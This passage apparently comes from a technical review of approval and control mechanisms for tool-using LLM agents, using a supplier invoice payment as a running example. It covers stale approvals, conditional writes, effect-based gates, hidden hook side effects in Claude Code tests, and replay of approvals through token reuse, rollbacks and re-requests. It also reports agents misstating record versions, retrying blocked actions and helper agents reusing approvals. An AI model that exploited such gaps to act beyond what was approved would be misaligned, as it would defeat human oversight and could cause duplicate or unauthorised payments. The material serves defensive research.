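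The approval has to cover both the action and the state. Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, combines them in a code that the sink checks:

$$\tau=\mathrm{MAC}_k\big(\mathrm{canon}(a)\,\|\,\mathrm{canon}(\pi(z))\,\|\,n\big).$$

Here $a$ is the action, $\pi(z)$ is the part of the state that matters for authorisation, $n$ is a nonce, and $\mathrm{MAC}_k$ is a fingerprint that only a holder of the secret key $k$ can produce. Shu tested it on 10,302 proposals, of which 4,403 had become invalid because of a later change:

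| What the system checked | Invalid actions that ran |
|---|---|
| Permission at approval time only | 100% |
| The action again at execution | 60.5% |
| The authorisation state again at execution | 39.0% |
| Both again at execution | 0% |

All four versions allowed every valid action. But in an external test suite, Shu's complete system allowed 25 per cent of the invalid effects, because the suite included conditions that $\pi(z)$ did not represent.

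The harness has to record the version the model saw, rather than rely on the model to report it. Zheng and colleagues found that unsafe writes got through in 4.9 per cent of decisions when the model wrote the version into its proposal, and in none when the harness recorded it. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a version other than the one it had seen in 43.7 per cent of its proposals. If the model saw version 17 but writes 18, and a harmful change has just moved the record to 18, the check passes even though the model never saw that change.

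Comparing versions at a gate outside the sink leaves the same gap as re-reading. A *conditional write* removes it by sending the expected version with the change itself:

```
mark invoice 1042 as paid
only if version = 17
```

The sink checks the version and makes the change in one indivisible step. If the record has moved to version 18, the sink makes no change and returns an error. Web services can do this with the HTTP header If-Match, Kubernetes (software that manages groups of servers) with a field called resourceVersion, and Amazon's DynamoDB database with condition expressions. *Incremental Consistency Execution for Autonomous Intelligent Systems* (2026) requires a version check on every payment's target at the moment of commitment, even if earlier checks succeeded.

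A gate outside the sink can't give the same guarantee. Clerks, other agents and the supplier's own software all send edits to the sink separately, and the sink determines the order in which they take effect. Another edit can arrive between the gate's check and its action, however quickly the gate acts.

A version usually covers one record, but a payment may also depend on a budget and a list of blocked suppliers. The strongest defence is therefore for the sink to check every relevant fact and act in a single operation, during which those facts cannot change. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a file that a program may delete only if no other record refers to it. They added this check to the delete command, but it still failed in all 100 trials when another program was in the middle of adding a reference. It stopped failing once both programs had to take the same lock before acting, so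 the programs that change the facts have to cooperate too.

The merged tools in TOCTOU-Bench cut the gap between two calls to 0.08 seconds by removing the model's reasoning time, but another program can still make a change in that gap unless the sink treats both calls as one operation.

Paying a supplier is harder because the invoice is in the company's accounts system but the money moves at the bank, which can't check whether the invoice is still at version 17. Lyu and colleagues suggest reservations as one solution for facts held elsewhere. The accounts system could use a conditional write to mark invoice 1042 as "payment in progress" and block edits until the bank replies. This works if every edit goes through the accounts system. It doesn't catch a revised invoice that the supplier has emailed but nobody has entered, and the invoice can stay locked if the bank's reply is lost.

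### Which changes should stop a payment

A strict check can reject nearly every approved action on a busy system. The next table compares three checks for invoice 1042. The first uses a counter that goes up after any edit to the accounts database, the second uses the version of the invoice record, and the third requires the invoice to be open, unpaid and for 500 dollars.

| Change after approval | Database counter | Invoice version | Conditions on the invoice |
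|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier revises the total to 900 dollars | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| A clerk attaches a note to the invoice | Stops | Stops | Pays |
| A colleague edits another invoice | Stops | Pays | Pays |
| The company puts the supplier on a separate blocked list | Stops | Pays | Pays |

In the middle rows, stopping the payment is a false alarm. In the PostgreSQL tests by Zheng and colleagues, a database counter blocked all of the actions that were still safe after a change, a version check blocked 80 per cent, and a condition check blocked none. In a heavy-load test, 16 programs made edits, 70 per cent of them configured to be harmless. Agents safely completed 77.8 per cent of attempts with the condition check, 33.5 per cent with the version check and 3.5 per cent with the counter. Most organisations' invoice records change far less often than the records in that test.

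In the last row, the condition check misses the problem because nobody included the blocked list in its conditions. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards outside their declared conditions, including an exhausted quota and an approval that had since expired. The condition check missed all five, while the version check caught the three that changed the record itself. A version check is therefore safer when developers aren't sure which fields matter, and a condition check is more practical when they can list those fields with some confidence. A company could also use both, so that the gate rechecks the conditions whenever the version changes.

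Lyu and colleagues built a system along these lines. It records the conditions that justify each action, rechecks those affected by a change, and then keeps the action, updates a detail such as a display name, returns the task to the agent for replanning or blocks the action. It gave the intended response in all 210,000 test runs, while a system that replanned after every version change discarded all 84,000 actions that were still justified. But the runs repeated only 15 scripted changes, and the developers had supplied the correct conditions for each. The tests therefore show that the method works when the list of conditions is complete, but they don't show whether such a list is easy to write.

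Some of the manager's reasons may not appear in any record. The manager might have approved invoice 1042 because the company expected a large customer payment that afternoon. If the money doesn't arrive, the invoice is still the same and every automatic check still passes. An approval form could let the manager add such a condition, but the system can check it only if the company has the relevant data.

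After a refusal, the agent may try again. Zheng and colleagues replayed 1,839 justified blocks and varied what they told the agent:

| Information given to the agent | Unsafe attempts to retry |
|---|---|
| The version changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The version changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
| A condition failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| The name of the failed condition and its current value | 1.6% |

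The models were small and ran locally, so larger models may behave differently. Even so, "the total is now 900 dollars, but the approval assumed 500" is a more useful error message than "version conflict". The gate should still check each new attempt, since the message only changes how often the agent tries.

### Approving the effect instead of the call

When a tool accepts "pay invoice 1042" and looks up the amount itself, the manager may approve the call before its effect is fixed. A call's effect can also change after approval if an alias gains new members, a search returns different rows or a default value changes. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, calls this failure *stale consent*.

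The paper proposes EffectGuard, software that wraps around an agent's tools. It first does a *dry run*, which works out the effects of a call without carrying them out. The approver then sees a concrete result, for example "500 dollars to the account ending in 4417". Just before execution, EffectGuard works out the effects again. If $E_0$ is the set of effects that the approver saw and $E_1$ is the set about to occur, the action may run only if

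$$E_1\subseteq E_0.$$

If the invoice has risen to 900 dollars, the new effect isn't in the approved set, so the payment stops. If someone approves deleting four rows and only three still exist, the deletion can go ahead because its effect is now smaller.

The evaluation used 1,377 valid proposals from real language models in four controlled settings, each with four API designs. Approving the tool, the session or the arguments led to unsafe, broader effects in 7.8 per cent of proposals. EffectGuard allowed none of these effects and blocked no harmless actions. Locking the approved state also prevented the unsafe effects, but it blocked some harmless actions. Approving arguments after the system had filled in their current values was possible in only 49.0 per cent of cases, and it still failed when a reference later pointed to something else or a default value changed.

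The 7.8 per cent figure depends on the tools and changes the researchers chose, so it is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary workplaces. Calls with references that the service resolved later produced many more opportunities for stale consent than calls with concrete values. Developers can therefore avoid part of the problem without a dry run by requiring every payment call to include the amount and account number.

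Approving effects helps the manager, because a payment of 500 dollars to a known account is easier to judge than a tool call. But if the call fixes the amount at 500 dollars, its direct effect stays the same after the supplier revises the invoice to 900. A gate that only compares this effect with the approved set will let the payment through. To stop it, the gate must also check that the invoice total is still 500 dollars.

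Dry runs also depend on the sink. A database can often make changes inside a transaction, let the gate inspect them and roll them back if they are wrong. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such transactions to inspect changes before they become permanent. A bank may offer no preview, and nobody can recall an email after the mail server has sent it. A script may give a different result on its second run, or have effects that the preview did not cover. The facts can also change between the final dry run and the execution if the two are separate requests, just as they can after a re-read.

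Asking for new approval after every change is difficult when changes are frequent. Suppose the agent wants to buy shares or foreign currency, and the price changes every few seconds. By the time the manager has read and approved one price, the system may have to request approval of another. The manager could approve several prices without a purchase going through, and would probably read each new request less carefully.

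The manager can avoid this by approving a limit, such as "buy if the total is at most 550 dollars, before five o'clock". The sink can then check the current price as it makes the purchase. The limit should allow only price movements the manager would accept, because the agent may use all of it. There is little reason to allow any movement for invoice 1042, because invoices rarely change between approval and payment, and a manager would want to see an increase from 500 to 900 dollars.

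## Effects beyond the approved call

An approved call can run exactly as written, with nothing relevant changed since the approval, and still have effects that weren't in its text. This happens when the call triggers other software, such as a build script, a database trigger or a *hook* (a script that runs automatically when a certain event occurs). With invoice 1042, the bank might pay the approved 500 dollars into the right account and also add the supplier to the company's list of trusted payees. If the bank already did this for every new payee, the approval wasn't stale, but the list appeared in neither the call nor the approval card.

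Wang gives an example using Git, a common tool for recording versions of code. Git saves only the files that a developer has *staged*, or marked for inclusion. A developer approves the command `git commit -m "wip"`, expecting it to save the staged files. But the project has a hook that stages every changed file just before each commit, so the commit also includes scratch notes that the developer had edited but not staged. The agent ran exactly the approved command, and the command is an ordinary one, so neither a digest check nor a filter for dangerous commands would stop it.

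### The Claude Code measurements

Wang sorted the ways an approval can fail to match its result into six classes. Wang tested Claude Code on one scenario per class, except for the Tool class, which had two, and ran each scenario 19 or 20 times. For each scenario, Wang wrote a rule for which effects the approval permits. The approval covers what its text names or directly produces, but excludes one chosen resource that the call can reach only through something the text doesn't mention. A test program can therefore read its usual test files without breaking the rule.

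| Class | Failure in the test | Runs with the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | An approved test command starts a script that reads a file outside the approval | 20 of 20 |
| Argument | The approved commit includes the unstaged notes | 9 of 20 |
| Tool, different tool | The agent reaches a server from the command line, with approval only for a web-fetching tool | 0 of 19 |
| Tool, same name | The approved command name starts a different program, which changes a file | 20 of 20 |
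| Temporal | A rule from an earlier session still applies in a new one | 20 of 20 |
| Delegation | A helper agent uses the main agent's approval | 18 of 19 |
| Semantic | The description for the approver leaves out the file that the command touches | 2 of 20 |

The Scope, Argument and same-name results concern effects beyond the approved call. The Temporal and Delegation results concern reusing an approval, and the Semantic result is a rough automatic measure of wrong descriptions.

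The commit failed in 45 per cent of runs (95 per cent interval, 26 to 66 per cent). Claude Code did not detect the hook in the other runs either. In most of those, the agent tried a narrower commit that named only the file it was saving, and the harness blocked it because the text didn't match the approved command. In one, the agent never tried to commit. The rate therefore depends largely on how the model worded its command.

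The rates of 100 per cent are even weaker evidence of frequency, since a planted script does the same thing every time it runs. They do show that the harness could not detect what the script did. In one same-name run, the model reasoned that using its read permission to write would exceed what the user had allowed, and it declined to write anything. But the substituted program had already changed the file during the earlier read.

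### A token that checks the call

Wang also built a defence, a keyed token covering seven fields: the approver, the agent, the session, the tool, the arguments, the scope of the grant and the expiry. Before each call, a guard program recomputes the token from what it can observe and refuses the call if nothing matches. Wang replayed 118 recorded runs through this guard, leaving out the same-name test.

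The guard stopped all 18 delegation failures and all 20 session failures, although the "earlier session" was an invented value, not a recorded one. It stopped none of the 20 Scope failures and only one of the nine bad commits, which is no statistical evidence of an improvement ($p=1$). It blocked that commit because the agent had added a harmless status command after it, so the command no longer exactly matched the approved one. In a separate live run, the guard refused five of the agent's six commands and allowed the approved commit, which again included the notes.

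More fields of the same kind would not help. Compare two projects that differ only in whether they have the hook. The command, tool, agent and session are identical, yet the harness should allow the commit in one project and ask again in the other. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Approval Laundering*, a separate paper despite its name, prove that no rule can manage this if it sees the same information in both cases. Let $\mu$ give the probability of each answer when the rule sees that information. Since the two answers exclude each other,

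$$\mu(\text{allow})+\mu(\text{ask again})\le 1.$$

The rule cannot always allow the commit in one project and always ask again in the other. Making the rule stricter or partly random only shifts errors from one project to the other.

Zhang and colleagues, whose EffectMatch system uses transactions instead, demonstrated the limit with a language model. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol 38 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair looked identical before execution, but one would have a hidden harmful effect. The model let 8 clean requests through and held back 30 harmful ones. That made 38 correct decisions out of 76, the most any reviewer could achieve without seeing more.

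Recording the hook in the approval evidence isn't enough either. Wang points out that the hook was there before the approval, so comparing the project's current state with its state at approval shows no change. Before the hook's effect becomes permanent, someone has to work out what the hook does.

Software can do part of this by reading the project's configuration in advance. Zhang, Xia and colleagues compared approval records with actual effects in 111 runs, using six broad kinds of effect, such as file changes and network access. In 40 runs, the record omitted at least one kind that occurred. General knowledge of the command, such as the fact that installing a package writes files, reduced this to 17 runs, and the project's own configuration reduced it to 13. In a further test on 17 workflows, predictions fixed before execution included about 93 per cent of the kinds of effect that occurred.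 But "writes files" is true of the commit with or without the notes, so the developer would need a prediction that names the files.

### Objections to the study

Wang's paper is a single-author working draft that had not yet gone out for review, covering one harness with one model. Wang tried to repeat the work on Codex CLI, but the scriptable version never called the hook needed to observe its decisions, so there is no comparison. Every valid run in the main study also loaded extra plugins and a summary of an earlier session, which could have influenced the model's choices. Twenty such runs may contain less information than 20 independent ones, so the interval for the commit may be too narrow.

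The first scoring program also wrongly counted a run as safe if the harness had refused any call in it, even when another call had already reached the forbidden file. A manual check exposed the error, and correcting it raised the Scope result from 16 to 20 of 20. Wang discloses the correction, but the same person designed the scenarios, set the rules and checked the scores while able to see the program's verdicts.

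Zhang, Xia and colleagues provide some evidence beyond Wang's constructed environments. They ran fixed versions of public software projects and found an effect missing from the approval record in 10 of 11 runs. In Vite, a tool for building websites, an approved package installation also ran a setup script and wrote files. The researchers found matching gaps in Claude Code, GitHub Copilot CLI and Qwen Code, so the mechanism isn't limited to one harness. It's less clear whether the gaps do harm, since many developers know that installing a package writes files, and general knowledge of the commands accounted for eight of the ten gaps.

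Wang's reading of what users approve is harder to defend with data. According to the draft, hooks that stage everything are a common convention. A developer who set up such a hook may want every changed file in every commit, in which case the approved command did what the developer expected. A newcomer to the project might be dismayed by the same commit. Likewise, a finance manager might be glad that the bank saves the supplier's details. The harness can't detect the extra effect under either reading, but the 45 per cent is a failure rate only if Wang's reading is right.

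### Comparing the result with the approval

EffectMatch avoids guessing what the approver meant by requiring a list of permitted results. Before the action runs, the application that manages the task writes a *manifest*, which states the lasting changes that the action may make and what must stay the same. If the call marks invoice 1042 as paid in the company's accounts database, the approved changes are

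$$A=\{\text{invoice 1042: pending}\rightarrow\text{paid}\}.$$

The agent must not write this list, since it could then approve its own side effects.

The system ties the manifest to the task's current state and to a single execution, and a crash does not restore a used permission.

Next, EffectMatch checks every route by which the action could make a lasting change. It must be able to observe or block each one, and it refuses to start if it finds a route it can do neither with. It then runs the action inside a database transaction that it holds open. The database records every write during this time, including writes by triggers that the call never mentioned. If a trigger also creates a notification, the observed changes are

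$$E=A\uplus\{\text{new notification}\},$$

where $\uplus$ adds an item to the list and keeps any duplicates.

EffectMatch commits the transaction only if $E=A$ and there is evidence that $E$ is complete. Here it would undo both the notification and the invoice update. It also rejects a result that lacks an approved change, whereas EffectGuard, which compares effects before execution, accepts a smaller effect than the approved one. EffectMatch also saves its verdict so that a later step that relies on the update, such as reconciling the accounts, doesn't start if the update was rejected.

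Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding, dropping, repeating or altering changes in database and business tasks, with three runs of each case:

| Test | Correct results kept by EffectMatch | Wrong results accepted without the comparison | Wrong results accepted by EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 database tasks | 9 of 9 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| 12 business tasks | 36 of 36 | 117 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
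| 206 business tasks | 618 of 618 | 492 of 492 | 0 of 492 |

EffectMatch rejected no correct results in these tests. A simpler system, which discarded the whole result whenever a tool reported an error, discarded 21 of the 618 correct results in the largest test. In those 21 cases, the task had recovered from the error and finished properly.

The largest test is weaker evidence than its size suggests because its manifests came from saved results of the same calls, so a clean repeat was almost certain to match them. For the 15 tasks in the smaller tests, the researchers worked out the permitted changes from the request and the starting data before the action ran. This is closer to real use, but they chose business tasks whose requests left no important choice open.

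With live agents, EffectMatch initially saved 51 of 54 correct results. It held back the other three because the agent never called the tool that marks a task as finished. After a change made the system run its check automatically at the end, three repeat runs succeeded. Crashes also caused needless stops. In 90 test runs, the process crashed after saving the correct result but before recording the verdict, and each time the system held back later work pending reconciliation.

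EffectMatch added only about one millisecond to a typical business task in the tests, and checking the routes in the database test took 15 milliseconds. Writing manifests is likely to be a much bigger burden. If the accounts database adds a line to a monitored log with every payment, the manifest has to include that line, or EffectMatch will reject every payment. Somebody also has to update the manifests when the database's triggers change. This work seems worthwhile for a few frequent, valuable actions such as paying invoices, but much less so for a coding agent that may run a different command every minute.

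### When the effect cannot be undone

EffectMatch can discard a change only while it controls whether that change becomes permanent. For outside services that don't give it this control, it can restrict the request beforehand and inspect the result afterwards. The researchers tested the inspection on GitHub, a website for sharing code, by changing issue titles outside the system. EffectMatch detected all 40 changes and stopped the next step each time, but the altered titles stayed in place.

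A check after the payment of invoice 1042 could likewise show that the supplier is now on the trusted list. The company could remove the entry, but another payment might already have skipped the bank's check. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, notes that payments and messages often can't be undone because the agent doesn't own the systems they change. The company can only make up for them, for instance by asking for a refund. EffectMatch treats such a correction as a new action that needs its own approval. Checking afterwards still helps contain the damage, especially if each effect is linked to the records that justified it, as the survey recommends.

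*Cordon* (2026), a transaction system for agents, counts an external effect as committed once the agent sends it. A check can prevent such an effect only if it comes before sending. A sandbox makes this possible for many commands. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, which saves a snapshot of the workspace and runs each command there with the network switched off. A language model then reads a short report of what the command changed, which secrets it read and where it tried to connect. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result of that run; otherwise it restores the snapshot. Caper doesn't run the command a second time, so the real execution can't differ from a preview.

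The researchers tested Caper on 102 dangerous tasks in which an innocent-looking tool deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a safe counterpart with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Approval method | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Model reads the conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Model also reads predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
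| Caper, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions prevented slightly more harm than observation, but the model still blocked most of the safe twins. YoloFS shows the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and leaves the agent to undo them. With YoloFS, 35.3 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The agent reversed changes in 66 tasks, and 33 of the 36 tasks in which it reversed nothing ended in harm. YoloFS ran inside Claude Code, which might have affected the comparison, but Caper's harm rate in the same harness was 6.9 per cent.

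Caper can also miss some effects. A program may behave differently when it detects a sandbox, or delay its damage until later, and the tests included no attacker who adapted in this way. Because the network is off during the trial run, a command cannot complete a payment. The report would show the attempted connection to the bank, but not what the bank would do with the request.

For the supplier's payment, the company could ask whether the bank offers a draft payment that shows every resulting change before release. If it doesn't, the company can give the agent a login that can pay but cannot edit the trusted list, provided this restriction also blocks the bank's automatic additions. If the bank adds every new payee regardless, the approval card should show that addition next to the amount so the manager can decide on both.

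## Replay: one approval executed more than once

In a replay, one approval leads to more executions than it allows. The manager approves a single payment of 500 dollars for invoice 1042, and the supplier receives 1,000. Both payments match the approved call in every field, so a gate that only compares digests accepts both. To refuse the extra payment, the gate needs a record that somebody has already used the approval. That record can be missing in three ways:

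| Form | What happens with invoice 1042 | What the gate lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Token replay | The agent presents the same approval token twice | A record that the token is spent |
| Rollback replay | The harness restores a save from before the payment | A record that survives the restore |
| Semantic replay | The agent asks again and gets a new token for the old approval | A record of the manager's decision, not just of the token |

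### The same token presented twice

The signature on an approval token is still valid after the payment has gone out, so a service that checks only the signature will accept the token again. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated approval service. Reuse succeeded in both attempts when the service checked only the signature, and always failed when the service also kept a list of used tokens.

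The gate must check that list and mark the token as used in one indivisible step, called *atomic consumption*. If checking and marking are separate operations, two copies of the token that arrive together can both pass. In Kodathala and colleagues' formal model of their gateway, this step is enough to limit each approval to one execution, even if the display is dishonest or the manager is inattentive. When they removed the step, single use failed but the other main properties still held.

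### A saved run in which the approval looks unspent

If the harness records used approvals only inside the saved run, restoring an earlier save marks a used approval as unused again. If that approval was for a bank payment, restoring the save doesn't reverse the payment, so the agent could make it a second time under the same approval.

Kodathala and colleagues found that five of the runtimes they audited could execute one approval twice: the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph, Google ADK, Agno and Pydantic AI. These runtimes recorded that an approval had been used only in the state of the run, and the approval had no nonce or expiry of its own. When the researchers rolled a run back and resumed it, the approved call therefore ran again. The OpenAI SDK had passed the substitution test, so a runtime can protect a call's arguments and still run it twice. The approval gates in CrewAI and AutoGen passed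 the replay test because they required a new approval for every call.

An attacker can cause a rollback without any access to the saved run. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a LangGraph workflow in which one step sends a payment and then fetches the receipt from a service the attacker controls. LangGraph saves progress only when the whole step has finished. The service returns an error after the payment has gone through, so the step fails, and the run resumes from the save made just after approval and pays again. An ordinary outage at the receipt service would have the same effect.

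Changing the order of acting and saving doesn't prevent recovery errors. The study interrupted 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, each between the action and the save. Recovery went wrong in 90 cases when the action came first and in 93 when the save came first. Acting first can lead to a repeated payment, while saving first can leave a record of a payment that never happened.

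These rates are high because the researchers put the interruption at the worst possible point. In 1,735 runs of ordinary benchmark tasks, Wu, Li and colleagues found 40 (2.3 per cent) in which a rollback erased the record of an outside effect. But few of those tasks had lasting effects on outside services, so an agent that pays bills all day would be more exposed.

An ordinary resume after an approval pause can run an action twice. Khan (2026) found in *Stop Means Stop* that the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph restart the paused step from its beginning, so everything the step did before the pause happens again. Suppose a step pays invoice 1042 and then requests a manager's approval to email the receipt. When the manager agrees, the step restarts and pays the supplier again. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour, and a developer can avoid it by putting the payment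 in a separate step. Three other frameworks in the study kept completed work when they resumed.

### A new token for an old decision

Semantic replay can happen even if the gate never accepts a used token. When the agent loses the bank's reply and asks again, the issuer has a record that the old token was used, but not that the manager's single approval was used too, so it issues a new token.

Xu and colleagues therefore keep a record of the decision. They begin with the *action identity*,

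$$\sigma=(P_u,\,h_c,\,h_a,\,R),$$

where $P_u$ is the user who authorises the action, $h_c$ and $h_a$ are fingerprints of the operation and its complete arguments, and $R$ is the target. The session, the task and the agent carrying out the action are left out. They limit where the approval may be used, but opening a new session doesn't give anyone permission to pay again. The digest in the gateway of Kodathala and colleagues does include the session and the time, which helps with binding but makes it unsuitable for recognising the same payment in a later session.

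A *confirmation event* $e_u$ is one authenticated decision by the user about one displayed request. If a poor connection makes the manager's phone send the same answer twice, that is still one event. The *budget* $b$ is the number of executions that the confirmation allows, which is one for invoice 1042. Together they form the authorisation

$$\alpha=(\sigma,\,e_u,\,b).$$

A token is only a temporary representation of $\alpha$. CapLease keeps a permanent ledger with at most one record for each pair of $\sigma$ and $e_u$. If the agent asks again under the same confirmation, it gets the existing record and no additional budget.

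### Why the budget limits the payments

Each record has $b$ *slots*, and each slot allows one execution. Let $N_{\text{issue}}$ be the number of slots made available, $N_{\text{admit}}$ the number admitted for execution, and $N_{\text{effect}}$ the number of payments the bank makes. Xu and colleagues show that

$$N_{\text{effect}}\le N_{\text{admit}}\le N_{\text{issue}}\le b.$$

Each inequality has its own reason and its own assumptions:

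| Step | Why it holds | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| $N_{\text{issue}}\le b$ | The ledger has one record per action and confirmation, with a fixed number of slots | Equivalent calls get the same identity, tool descriptions are correct, a confirmation keeps its identifier, and the ledger never returns to an earlier state |
| $N_{\text{admit}}\le N_{\text{issue}}$ | The ledger admits each slot only once | The ledger applies competing changes one at a time, and nobody can forge an approval or an executor's identity |
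| $N_{\text{effect}}\le N_{\text{admit}}$ | Every attempt for a slot carries the same idempotency key | The bank acts on each key only once |

With $b=1$, the bank pays invoice 1042 at most once. This bound on payments depends on how the bank behaves, unlike the bounds on issuing and admission. It also requires that the agent cannot pay without going through the ledger.

### A crash after the bank has paid

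A slot moves through three states, Issued, Prepared and Committed. Suppose the program that sends the payment crashes just after the bank has paid:

| Event | State of the slot | Money sent |
|---|---|---|
| The manager confirms the payment | Issued | 0 |
| The ledger admits the slot and creates a key | Prepared | 0 |
| The bank receives the call with the key and pays | Prepared | 500 dollars |
| The program crashes before it reads the receipt | Prepared | 500 dollars |
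| After a restart, it sends the same call with the same key | Prepared | 500 dollars |
| The bank returns the original receipt, and the ledger checks its key | Committed | 500 dollars |

After the restart, "Prepared" shows only that the payment was allowed to start. The program can send the call again with the same key without knowing whether the money moved. If the bank hadn't received the call before the crash, it makes the payment now; otherwise, it recognises the key and only returns the receipt.

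The ledger has to save the Prepared state before the call goes out, because it can't share a transaction with the bank. Otherwise, a crash could leave the slot marked Issued after the bank had paid.

The key also has to come from the ledger. CapLease calculates it as

$$k=H(\nu\,\|\,j\,\|\,\text{tool}),$$

where $\nu$ identifies the record and $j$ the slot, so every attempt for that slot has the same key. A language model may invent a different one. Zheng, Yang and colleagues used Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B to make transfers through a simulated bank, which detected duplicates by a reference that the model generated. They then restored the agent to a point before the transfer. It made a duplicate transfer in all 10 trials, each time with a new reference, and in none of 10 trials without a restore.

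Two other designs also prevent reuse of a slot while its outcome is unknown. *From Evidence to Effect* (2026) uses up the approval and reserves the effect in a single transaction, then allows a retry only after the outside service has confirmed that the effect did not occur. In *When AI Agents Commit* (2026), a timeout or a missing receipt can't release a reservation. If a timeout returned the slot to Issued, the system would be assuming that no money had moved just because the bank hadn't replied.

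### Two workers and one slot

Suppose two copies of the payment program find the approval for invoice 1042 in the Issued state at the same moment. Each sends the ledger the same instruction:

```
change slot 1 to Prepared
only if it is still Issued
```

The ledger applies the two instructions one after the other. The first changes the slot to Prepared, and its worker gets permission to send the payment. The second changes nothing because the slot is already Prepared, so its worker doesn't get permission to start a payment. The workers don't need to communicate or have synchronised clocks.

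If the manager withdraws the approval while a worker is claiming the slot, the outcome also depends on which comes first in the ledger. The payment can't start if the withdrawal is first, but a withdrawal after the claim is too late. When the agent delegates the payment to a helper, the helper's permission uses up part of the existing budget, so delegation doesn't create another slot.

Xu and colleagues had eight workers compete for each of 282 approved actions and found no double execution. They also ran 28,200 races between a withdrawal and a claim, split between CapLease and a simpler ledger, and found no violations.

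### How often agents ask again

To measure how often agents produce these repeats, the researchers combined 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain outcome, three model families and three random seeds, for a total of 10,152 trajectories. The agent proposed an equivalent call again in 4,036 of them (39.8 per cent).

| Uncertain outcome | Trajectories with an equivalent repeat proposal |
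|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58.0% |
| Timeout | 46.0% |
| Ambiguous result | 31.0% |
| Delegation or restart | 24.0% |

The behaviour appeared in all the model families, at rates from 36 to 44 per cent. An agent that never received the bank's reply has good reason to try again, so a repeated payment isn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers deliberately left the agents in doubt, so these rates don't measure what share of everyday payments an agent would repeat.

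The researchers then tested whether different controls would let these repeats through. Ordinary single-use token checks blocked every reuse of an old token, but the issuer supplied a new token for every equivalent request. *SUDP* (2026) uses *operation-bound grants*, where a separate custodian holds the user's credential and uses it only for one operation that the user has authorised. The custodian rejected reused grants but accepted a new grant for the same payment. CapLease and the simpler ledger issued no additional authority and made no duplicate payments when the bank honoured keys.

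The result for operation-bound grants depends on how the system creates a new grant. In SUDP as Kodathala and colleagues describe it, the user's device makes a fresh signature for each grant. A second grant would need a second tap from the manager, which CapLease would also accept as a new confirmation event. The failure in the tests seems to require software that can create several grants from one confirmation.

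The crash tests are more informative than the contrast between total failure and total success, which follows from the designs. Xu and colleagues ran 12,000 sequences in which they killed and restarted the process at one of 12 points. None produced a duplicate payment when the sink honoured the key. All 1,128 tests with legitimate budgets of one, two, five or ten executions used the full budget, so the system did not prevent duplicates by refusing everything. The three ledger steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

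### Why a plain ledger does as well

CapLease gives the executing program a signed lease containing the action, the confirmation, the budget and the expiry. The simpler server ledger stores the same information but gives the program only an authenticated reference to it. Both use the same states, database transactions and idempotency keys, and they gave the same protection in the tests.

The signature doesn't prevent replay because the signed text is the same before and after the payment. With or without a signature, the program has to check the ledger to see whether the slot is still free. The lease is useful when separate components need to read an approval's terms and check that nobody has altered them. A company with a single payment service can use the plain ledger and avoid building the lease.

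### What breaks the guarantee

If somebody restores the ledger from yesterday's backup, it will show a payment made today as unpaid. This is rollback replay in the ledger itself. Zheng, Yang and colleagues cite a bug report for HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, in which a single-use token reappeared after somebody restored a snapshot.

One defence is a hardware counter that can only go up. In *Trust Management as a Service* (2020), a system called PALÆMON compares the counter with a version number in its database when it starts, and shuts down if they differ. If they match, it raises the counter before accepting requests, so an old copy of the database no longer matches. A crash also leaves the two numbers unequal, so an operator needs a safe way to bring the service back. For invoice 1042, that would include checking the bank's statement before anyone uses a restored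 approval.

Wrong tool metadata, such as a false read-only label on the payment tool, can keep an action out of the ledger. Signing tool descriptions helps only against tampering. Xu and colleagues tested this with the descriptions of 27 high-risk tools. A system with signed descriptions rejected every attempt to relabel a tool as less dangerous, while one with unsigned descriptions accepted them all.

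The rules for recognising equivalent calls can also be incomplete. General rules missed 13.9 per cent of equivalent calls, while rules written for each tool missed 0.9 per cent. None of the 324 pairs of calls with different effects received the same identity.

A ledger also can't prevent repeats of actions it doesn't record. In *Agent Mesh*, Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak (2026) studied failures on a platform where agents write software. A permanent record prevented duplicate recovery actions, but the platform had no such record for package installations, writes to service databases or paid calls to language models. The study covers one platform, and the platform's own developers diagnosed the failures, but the limitation would apply to any ledger that covers only a list of actions.

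If the sink ignores idempotency keys, the ledger still admits only one slot, but recovery can send that slot's payment twice. Xu and colleagues confirmed this with a sink that didn't support the keys, which produced duplicates when the crash came after the effect but before the receipt.

### Hard case: the manager wants to pay twice

Suppose invoice 1042 is for 1,000 dollars and the supplier has agreed to two instalments of 500. The two payment calls are identical, so they have the same action identity. A system that refuses every repeated action will block the second instalment. A system that accepts every new request will pay the same instalment twice whenever an acknowledgement is lost and the agent retries.

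*ACRFence* proposes a defence in which a language model, after a restore, would compare each new call with a log of earlier ones and return the old response if they were equivalent. If the manager wanted a second payment after the restore, the agent would receive the first payment's receipt and the supplier would not be paid again. Zheng, Yang and colleagues had not yet built this defence, so nobody knows how often it would make this mistake.

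CapLease uses the confirmation to tell the cases apart. If the manager confirms the second instalment separately, the ledger creates a new record with its own slot and key, and the bank treats it as a separate payment. The manager can also approve both instalments at once with a budget of two. The two slots then have different keys, because each key is calculated partly from the slot number.

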